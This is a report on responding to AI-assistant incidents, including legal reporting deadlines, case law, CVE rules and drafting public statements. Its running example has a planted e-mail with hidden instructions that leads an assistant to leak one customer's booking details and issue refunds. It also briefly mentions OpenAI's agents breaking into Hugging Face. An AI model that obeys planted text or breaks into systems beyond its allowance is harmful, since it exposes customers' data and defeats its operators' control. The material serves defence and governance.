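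| Replace the agent's credentials | Stolen copies stop working | No benefit | An intruder loses access through them, unless he can collect the new ones | A short outage, including for other software that uses them |
| Block the agent's connections to outside services | Data can't leave by that route | No benefit | An intruder loses one way to take data out | The agent may lose live flight times |
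| Make the agent's memory and document store read-only | Nobody can plant more text there | The agent can't save a false statement and reuse it | An intruder has a harder time altering what the agent reads | Staff can't update old rules until they lift the restriction |
| List everyone who received a doubtful reply | The company finds people whose data may have leaked | It finds people who may act on a false answer | It finds people whose data may have leaked | Staff time, and more staff see personal data |

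Having staff approve replies and refunds protects customers in the most ways, but it is also likely to cost the most. Suppose that checking each of the 800 daily replies takes three minutes. That is 40 hours of work a day, or £1,000 at £25 an hour. If another leak would cost the company £20,000 and the checks would prevent it, they are worth paying for when the chance of a leak that day is above

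1,000 / 20,000 = 5%

These figures are invented, but with one possible leak already reported and no cause found, it would be hard to argue that the chance is below 5%. The case is stronger if we also count the false answers that staff would catch. The weak point is the reviewers, because five people would each have to check 160 drafts a day and may begin to approve them without looking anything up.

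Shutting the assistant down completely would avoid that problem and stop every bad reply. But it would leave all 800 customers a day waiting for staff to reply, and it would not remove an intruder who came in through the website. RockCyber considers shutdown legitimate but too disruptive to be the default.

The company should decide in advance which steps software may take automatically. RockCyber cites research suggesting that a fully automated response needs about 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake. Requiring staff approval is easy to reverse and costs £1,000 a day in this example, so an alarm could reasonably trigger it automatically at much lower confidence. A person should still decide whether to shut down the whole mailbox.

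## Who must be told, and how soon?

Legal deadlines may already be running while the travel company's staff contain the problem. Under most of the laws, the deadlines depend on what happened, such as a leak of personal data or a criminal's use of a software flaw. These laws don't mention prompt injection or hallucination, so diagnosing the failure matters mainly because it helps to establish what happened.

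### Leaked data and invented data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to the unauthorised disclosure of personal data, even by accident. The company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. UK law has the same 72-hour limit.

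If the man in the assistant's reply is real, a stranger has received his details and the company probably has a breach, whether the cause was a planted e-mail or a missing access check. A model's error can also lead to a breach if the model invents a booking number that happens to be his and the booking system doesn't check who is asking. Revealing his travel dates to one stranger is a small leak, but the dates show when his home may be empty, so the company would struggle to argue that there was no likely risk.

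The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), this was still a proposal on 20 August 2026. Under the proposed rule, the travel company might not have to report a leak this small.

If the man doesn't exist, nobody's data has leaked. But suppose the assistant had written that a real, named customer lost his refund because of fraud, and the model had made up the fraud. The GDPR's principle of accuracy would then apply. The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, and it normally has a month to answer a request for correction. The 72-hour notice is required only if there was also a breach of security.

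In March 2025 the privacy group noyb used this principle in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children, mixed in with correct details about his family and home town. Correcting such a statement is harder than correcting a booking, because the model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer can edit.

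### Exploited flaws and disrupted services

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and a national incident response team at the same time. For an actively exploited vulnerability, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

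The travel company sells holidays, so this duty, if it applies to anyone, would fall on a manufacturer whose software the company uses. The company could still start the manufacturer's reporting period by telling it about the problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) points out that the period runs from when the manufacturer learns of the problem, even if it learns from a customer's complaint or the news.

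Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A vulnerability chain fits this definition once criminals use it, but the researchers' own tests of EchoLeak would not count as active exploitation.

No official guidance appears to settle whether a successful prompt injection counts as an exploited vulnerability under the CRA. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow planted text fits those words. But the deadline for the final report makes sense only if a fix will exist, and manufacturers can't fix that tendency. If every successful injection counted, they would report the same weakness over and over. A sensible reading is that an injection counts when it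 uses a route the manufacturer could close, such as a faulty link filter, but a regulator might disagree.

The second trigger makes this question less important. According to Freshfields, an incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. An injection that gets an agent to send out customer files probably qualifies. The 24-hour and 72-hour stages are the same for both triggers, so a manufacturer that is unsure which one applies should still report.

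These reports create their own risk because they put details of unfixed flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the resulting registry an "extraordinary target" in the wrong hands.

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, applies to organisations rather than products, mostly medium and large ones in sectors such as energy, health and transport. It would normally cover an airline but might not cover a travel agent. After a significant incident, the organisation must submit an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. In the early warning it must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act, so an airline may have to say on the first day whether it thinks there was an attacker.

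### The AI Act and American laws

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

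A regulation amending the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. It is separate from the proposal to change the GDPR. The National Law Review reports that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

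A travel assistant probably won't be high-risk, but a chatbot that screens job applicants may well be. If the McHire exposure happened again in 2028, lawyers could argue over whether a default password on a login page counts as a malfunction of the AI system or only of the website around it.

In the United States, listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must disclose the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must decide without unreasonable delay. The SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on the company's systems or conducted through them, which can include an accidental exposure of customer data. An AI's false answer about baggage would be unlikely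 to qualify, even if it cost the company a lot of money.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models, not to companies that only use them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

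Both states define such an incident narrowly. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably count only if they had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in the way these laws describe.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Which failure can set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, breach | A breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | Injection or chain; hallucination only if it leads to real data |
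| GDPR, accuracy | False personal data about a real person | No notice; correction without delay | The person concerned, who can request correction | Mainly hallucination, but also planted or altered data |
| CRA, exploited vulnerability | A malicious actor uses a flaw in a product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | National response team and ENISA | Chain; injection **unsettled**; not hallucination |
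| CRA, severe incident | An incident that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | The same | Chain; probably injection; hallucination unlikely |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National response team or authority | Chain or injection; hallucination **unsettled** |
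| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority | Injection or hallucination; chain **unsettled** if the flaw lies outside the model |
| SEC rules | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Chain or injection; hallucination alone unlikely |
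| SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority suited to the danger | Any of them, but only in extreme cases |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | The same |

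Someone at the company should fill in a table like this before an incident and cross out the laws that don't apply. The travel company would probably be left with its contracts and the GDPR.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to compensate a customer for a chatbot's error even if it doesn't have to report the error to a regulator. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and was refused. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

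In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated misleading information from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

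Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The airline claimed protection under its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers calculated that the flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference, $650.88. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02.

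The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although people often cite it as an example. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot may have given a prewritten answer that was wrong or out of date. The tribunal didn't need to know which, because the customer had received a false statement either way. For the travel company, proving that the model hallucinated would therefore not be much of a defence against a passenger who paid extra for a 23 kg bag.

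The company might find a planted false answer a little easier to defend, since the claim depends on a lack of reasonable care. It could describe the precautions it took, but the passenger could reply that the company let strangers' e-mails influence what it told customers.

The decision has little formal authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts, even in British Columbia. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, with no lawyer on either side. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially, though he expected many similar cases. The tribunal's reasoning is persuasive mainly because it applies an ordinary rule about websites. A company with clear contract terms, and a lawyer to present them, might do better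 than Air Canada.

Later rulings on false statements by AI have been both for and against AI companies, though they concern defamation rather than a customer's losses. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had seen warnings about errors, checked the claim and not believed it, and that Walters had shown neither negligence by OpenAI nor any loss. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after Grok made a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

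Reliance explains much of the difference between *Moffatt* and *Walters*. Moffatt lost money because he believed the airline's chatbot, while the journalist in *Walters* didn't believe ChatGPT and published nothing. Customers usually have good reason to believe an airline about its own fares, so a company's assistant is more likely to lead to claims based on reliance than a general chatbot that carries many warnings.

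### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

None of the legal deadlines depends on a CVE number, but the rules for assigning one give the most detailed guidance on which AI failures are vulnerabilities. The organisations that assign CVE numbers, often the software's own makers, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under these rules, a vulnerability must be something in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Assigners must not decide a case solely because the technology is AI.

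A hallucination normally fails this test because nobody exploits anything and no attacker gains access. A prompt injection can pass it, depending on its effects. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical cases.

| Case | CVE number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planted e-mail gets an assistant to send files to a stranger | Yes, normally | An attacker gains access to data |
| A reworded injection gets past a detector but achieves nothing more | No, normally | All such detectors are imperfect, unless this one is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw |
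| A model invents a baggage limit | No | There is no security impact |
| A criminal publishes malware under a package name that models invent | Not for the malware | The rules exclude general-purpose malicious code |
| A website has a default password and a missing access check | Yes, one for each | Developers can fix them independently |

GitLab, which makes software for managing code, has a CVE record for a prompt-injection flaw. The copy in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so customers can tell whether they need to upgrade. A general warning that language models may follow planted text would not identify an update to install.

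NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should get a CVE number only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and only if the problem is specific to that model. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet both conditions. It compares them to databases in an SQL injection attack, where the fault is in the application that passed on the attacker's text, not in the database that ran it. It allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately given a hidden backdoor by poisoning its training data.

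NVIDIA releases models itself, so this view would spare it some CVE records. But the programme's AI working group held a similar opinion, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), and found that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. NVIDIA's claim that CVEs exist to track fixable weaknesses is weaker, because under the rules, assigners should number a vulnerability whether or not a fix is available. They should also assign a number when they can't reach a clear decision, so borderline injections should tend to get one.

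The rules suit single flaws better than vulnerability chains. Two flaws that developers can fix separately get two CVE numbers, but conditions that cause harm only in combination count as one vulnerability. The two OpenBSD bugs described earlier, which crashed a machine only when combined, could arguably count as one vulnerability or two. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys called for CVE information to show how flaws connect.

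Few CVE records concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 of them (roughly 1.57%) were relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those concerned traditional software flaws.

### When the deadline comes before the cause

Under the GDPR, the travel company has 72 hours to report the leak, starting when it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. It should report within that time even if it still doesn't know whether the cause was an injection or a software flaw, and it can supply the remaining details in stages.

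Suppose the customer forwards the strange reply at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and at 4.20 a clerk finds the man in the booking system. If the customer had no right to see his details, the notice is due at about 4.20 p.m. on Monday, because weekends count. Delaying the clerk's check until Monday morning may not extend the deadline, because regulators expect companies to investigate warnings promptly.

The first notice can describe what the company knows: the assistant sent one customer's name, hotel and travel dates to another, staff have switched off the refund tool, and the cause is under investigation. It should also say how many other people may be affected, or that nobody knows yet. Staff should log when they learned each fact, because they may later have to show when the reporting deadline began to run. They should not call the incident a "hallucination" or an "attack" without evidence, since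 the authority will compare the first notice with later ones.

Other laws also allow for incomplete information, and none of those described here requires a root cause. The AI Act lets a provider submit an initial report and complete it later, and the SEC has companies amend a filing once they have the missing details. According to IRMI, a RAISE Act report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

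Repairing the system can interfere with a later investigation. Under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching off a tool is unlikely to affect that evaluation, but retraining the model or deleting its memory might.

If the company reports a leak and the man turns out to be invented, it can correct the notice. European data protection authorities say there is no penalty for reporting an incident that proves not to be a breach. A company that fails to report a real breach can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

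## What should the public be told?

The data protection authority will accept the travel company's account in stages, but many customers will read only its first statement. They mostly want to know whether the problem affects them and what to do, and the company can often tell them both before it knows the cause. The cause matters to the public mainly because it affects whom they blame.

### How people assign blame

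W. Timothy Coombs, a communication scholar, developed situational crisis communication theory to help organisations decide what to say after something goes wrong. He starts from the idea that people look for the cause of a bad event. The more responsible they hold an organisation, the worse they think of it and the more it has to do to make amends.

Coombs sorts crises into three groups. In a victim crisis, such as an outsider tampering with a product, people see the organisation as a victim too and blame it little. In an accidental crisis, such as an unexpected equipment failure, they blame it somewhat more. In a preventable crisis, in which the organisation knowingly took a risk or broke the rules, they blame it heavily. Similar crises in the past or a poor reputation increase the blame.

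In every case, the organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves, then show concern and explain what it is doing. It should think about its reputation only after that. It can deny a false rumour. After an accident, it can explain that it didn't intend the harm or couldn't control what happened. After a preventable crisis, it should apologise and compensate people.

The three AI failures seem to fit these groups, until we ask what the company did beforehand.

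| Failure | Group at first sight | What would make it preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Victim, because an outsider tampered with what the assistant read | The company let an agent that reads strangers' e-mail issue refunds without a check |
| Hallucination | Accident, because the model made a technical error | The company knew that models make such errors and didn't compare replies with its records |
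| Vulnerability chain | Victim, because a criminal broke in | The company kept a default password or ignored an available patch |

If a planted e-mail caused the travel company's leak, the company was both a victim and at fault. This does not easily fit a theory that matches the response to one overall level of responsibility. If the company describes itself only as a victim, the man whose travel dates it sent to a stranger will reasonably object that he is the victim. The company should say that it was both attacked and at fault, and apologise for the part it controlled.

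The theory also deals with perceived responsibility. A company that kept quiet about the agent's permissions might escape blame for a while, so the theory can't replace a duty to be honest. The theory is hard to apply on the first day, when nobody knows which group the crisis belongs to.

### Before anyone knows the cause

A first statement can cover what the company observed, who may be affected, what it has stopped, what it doesn't know and when it will say more. If the travel company can already list everyone who may be affected, it can write to them directly. Otherwise, it could publish something like this:

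> On Friday our automated e-mail assistant sent a customer a reply containing a name, a hotel and travel dates that she did not recognise. We do not yet know whether these details belong to a real person, how they got into the reply or whether other customers have received similar replies. Staff now check every reply and refund before it goes out. We have not ruled out unauthorised access to our booking system. If you have received a message from us with details you do not recognise, please keep it and call us. We will post an update here at 8 p.m. today, even if we have nothing new to report.

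Everything in this statement is true whether or not the man exists. The company asks customers to call because the assistant reads the mailbox that e-mails would go to. It doesn't claim that "only one customer" received such a reply, because staff haven't finished searching. If a clerk has already looked the man up, the company can replace the first unknown with what the clerk found.

Saying "hallucination" at this stage would imply that no real person's data has leaked. If staff then found the man in the booking system, the company would have to tell him that it had publicly implied he did not exist.

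If the company says it was "hacked", customers may cancel cards and change passwords that nobody has stolen. They may also pay less attention to the company's next warning if it has to withdraw this one. Even if there was an attacker, "hacked" is too vague for customers to know what to do.

### Whom to warn

Attackers broke into two companies in October 2026, and the companies made opposite choices about whom to warn. Railway, which hosts software for developers, said that intruders might have obtained some customers' secret settings, which often contain passwords and keys to other services. According to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*, Railway's preliminary analysis suggested that only some users were affected, but the company told all users to replace their keys. It did not say what caused the breach or how many users were affected.

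Railway later concluded in its post-mortem that at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. It had therefore warned at least 53 unaffected workspaces for every affected one. The broad warning was still reasonable, because Railway couldn't yet tell which workspaces were affected and thieves run up charges on stolen keys quickly. Google's security researchers found that some victims of such thefts had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

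OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, announced the morning after its breach that 1.4% of one product's users were affected. It had emailed them all, and it told everyone else that no email meant no impact. This spared most users unnecessary work. But if OpenCode had missed an affected user, or a spam filter had caught the email, that user would have been wrongly told that they didn't need to act. A company should give such an assurance only if its logs are complete enough to support it.

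OpenCode also called the breach part of a "large scale distillation attack". Distillation means querying a model many times to train a copy of it, so the phrase describes what the attackers may have wanted, not how they got in. Railway suggested that its breach was part of a campaign against companies that run AI models. Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces*, a Romanian news report, then said that such attacks use malicious instructions to make AI systems reveal sensitive information.

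That is a description of prompt injection, but Railway's post-mortem describes a vulnerability chain. The attacker took a credential through an unknown flaw in the systems that build customers' software, and another internal system wrongly trusted it. This gave him a copy of Railway's code, which helped him find a configuration error that led to the customers' secrets. The early talk of AI probably contributed to the misunderstanding. Railway could have avoided this risk by leaving out the motive until it could also explain how the attacker got in.

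### Reassurance that didn't last

eMudhra, an Indian company, issued certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. On 17 October a researcher reported that the private keys behind eight of its intermediate certificates, which are used to sign other certificates, were weak enough for an outsider to work out. Anyone who did so could have made a fake website look genuine. AI-assisted tools reportedly helped the researcher, but the flaw was in eMudhra's own procedure for creating keys.

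eMudhra's (2026) statement page keeps its updates in order, so readers can see how the account changed. An early update said the company was investigating and that none of the eight had issued a certificate to a website. It cited public records that outsiders could check, which made the claim much stronger than an assurance alone.

The company's press release of 21 October went further. Business Standard's *eMudhra tanks 20%; why IT-enabled services stock sank in Wednesday's trade?* (2026) reports that eMudhra said its infrastructure had not been compromised, no data had been breached and all its physical and logical security controls "remained intact". It was still looking for the root cause at the time. Its leaders later promised to explain "why our controls failed to detect it", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls remained intact.

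ETV Bharat's *eMudhra Shares crash 20 Per Cent To 52-week Low* (2026) quotes eMudhra co-founder Kaushik Srinivasan as saying there was "no impact to subscribers" because the weak keys had issued no certificates. It was true that the keys had issued none, but browser makers had also stopped trusting the root certificate above them. A group of US customers held roughly 30,800 certificates under the affected hierarchy and had to move to another. eMudhra had acknowledged the effect on this group in one of its updates.

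It also assured customers that another of its roots, G1, remained active and "fully supported". By 5 November it was announcing dates on which Chrome, Firefox and Apple would stop trusting G1, either entirely or for new certificates. A company shouldn't offer reassurance about decisions that others make.

After several of these updates, eMudhra's leaders published a much better note. They wrote of the researcher's report, "They were right", and "The flaw was ours." They apologised to customers and to partners who had been left to answer questions, said a script error had caused the weak keys, and still promised a full analysis. In Coombs's terms, eMudhra had moved from limiting its responsibility to accepting it.

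It is impossible to say how much the earlier wording contributed to the fall in eMudhra's share price. The shares fell 43% in five days (Korgaonkar, 2026, *eMudhra extends fall; stock down 43% in five days*), although the company said the affected business brought in only about 1% of its revenue. In the same week, browser makers were withdrawing trust and the Indian government had begun an investigation, and either could have frightened investors whatever the company said.

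### Advice that states its limits

The volunteers and staff behind PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites, had less time because somebody had published a working exploit for two critical flaws before a patch existed. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that the PHP Foundation first told website owners to prepare for a patch, so they could act as soon as it arrived.

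The security advisory in the project's *News Archive* (2026) then listed the affected installations, the versions that fixed the flaws and temporary measures for anyone who couldn't update at once. It warned that these measures "do not make an installation safe". It said that changing one setting would block the known attacks through user sessions but not other variants. When a related problem emerged later, the project could tell people who had already changed that setting to keep the change.

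Leaving out such limits, as many companies would for fear of alarming people, might have led website owners to believe that one changed setting had solved the problem and to put off the update. The NCSC advised organisations that couldn't fix a system promptly to consider taking it offline, and owners could weigh that advice properly only if they knew how little the temporary measures guaranteed. The travel company's first statement mentions the booking system for a similar reason, since checking replies won't stop an intruder who uses the website.

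### Once the cause is known

The company can now be specific, and it should include its own part in the failure. The details in these three drafts are invented. The first assumes that investigators found a planted e-mail.

> On Friday our assistant sent one customer's name, hotel and travel dates to another customer and issued a refund he had not asked for. A stranger had e-mailed us hidden instructions, and the assistant followed them. We should not have given it access to every booking or let it issue refunds without a check. We are sorry, and we have told the customer whose details we disclosed. The assistant can now open only the bookings of the customer it is answering, and staff approve every refund.

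A lawyer may object to "which we should not have done" because a claimant could quote it. The company could drop those words and keep the fact about the permissions, which customers need to understand why the repair will help.

If the model made the man up, the statement has to explain how the company knows.

> On Friday our AI assistant told a customer about another traveller and his refund, but it had made both up. We found no such traveller in our booking records, no such refund in our payment records and no source for the details in the text the assistant had read. We should have checked the reply before it went out, and we are sorry for the confusion. Software now compares the names and booking numbers in every reply with the customer's file. If you have lost money because of something the assistant told you, please call us.

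"Made both of them up" is better than "hallucinated" because, as the Bospar poll suggested, many people don't know the term's technical meaning. Cursor had to make a similar correction in April 2025, after its AI support bot told users of its coding tool about a policy that limited them to one device. A co-founder replied publicly that the bot was wrong and there was no such policy. He also said the company was checking whether a recent security change had caused the unexpected logouts users were asking about, so he corrected the false answer without assuming that it explained the whole problem.

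For a vulnerability chain, customers mainly need to know what the intruder could reach.

> An intruder stole a staff password through a fault in our website, then used a fault in our booking software to move records between customers' accounts. As a result, our assistant sent one customer another customer's name, hotel and travel dates. The intruder could have seen the names and travel plans of 2,300 customers, but not their card details. We are sorry, and we have written to all of these customers. We have repaired both faults and replaced all staff passwords. We are still checking whether the intruder copied any records and will publish the result by Friday.

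This draft mentions the assistant because the strange reply may already be public, and readers would otherwise assume that the AI caused the leak. It leaves open the question of what the intruder took because repairing the faults doesn't settle it.

### Blaming the times

Companies may be tempted to present a break-in as one of many that nobody could have prevented. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned after the PHP emergency that newly found flaws could soon overwhelm existing defences and that stability might not return for about 18 months. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities* notes that he didn't say which events had prompted the warning.

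Some evidence supports the first part of the forecast. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a steep rise in high- and critical-severity CVE records after April 2026. Both counts measure reported flaws rather than attacks, and neither shows that the trouble will last eighteen months. Anthropic also sells models that find such flaws, though Clinton mostly advised basic measures, such as cutting off outside access to the most sensitive networks.

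A forecast about the whole industry doesn't explain one company's incident, and it may increase the company's responsibility, because a widely publicised risk is harder to call unforeseeable. Railway described its response as a "contest of agent speed" against attackers using AI models without safety restrictions, but it didn't publish the evidence for this. Customers could learn more from its account of the credential that an internal system should never have accepted, and from its promise to cover losses that the AI providers refused to refund.

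### Who approves the wording

The lead technical investigator should approve every factual claim about the cause, the number of people affected and the repair. The communications staff should write the statement, and a lawyer should check it against the notice to the regulator. If either changes a factual claim, the investigator should approve it again. One senior manager should then decide when to publish.

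Public-relations and security staff will probably disagree about what to say. In Poremba's article for IBM, *PR vs cybersecurity teams*, communications consultant Melanie Ensign finds that public-relations staff think about journalists and customers, while security staff worry about embarrassing themselves in front of their peers with an inaccurate detail. Both concerns are useful, but without the other group's input, public-relations staff may promise too much and security staff may write something that no customer can follow.

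A shared record makes such disagreements easier to settle. The Google slides by Kumakaw make the same role responsible for the main communication channels and for a live document used as the "source of truth". At the travel company, each claim in a statement should match an entry in that document that records the evidence and the time somebody confirmed it. Staff would need to complete their search before saying "No other customers are affected". If they have searched only Friday's replies, the statement can say that they have found no other affected customers in those replies.

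The investigator who approves the statement can remove claims he can't support, but he shouldn't hold back the whole statement until he knows the cause. Ideally, he isn't the engineer who gave the assistant its permissions. In a small company he may be, and then someone else should read the evidence before the company says whose fault it was.
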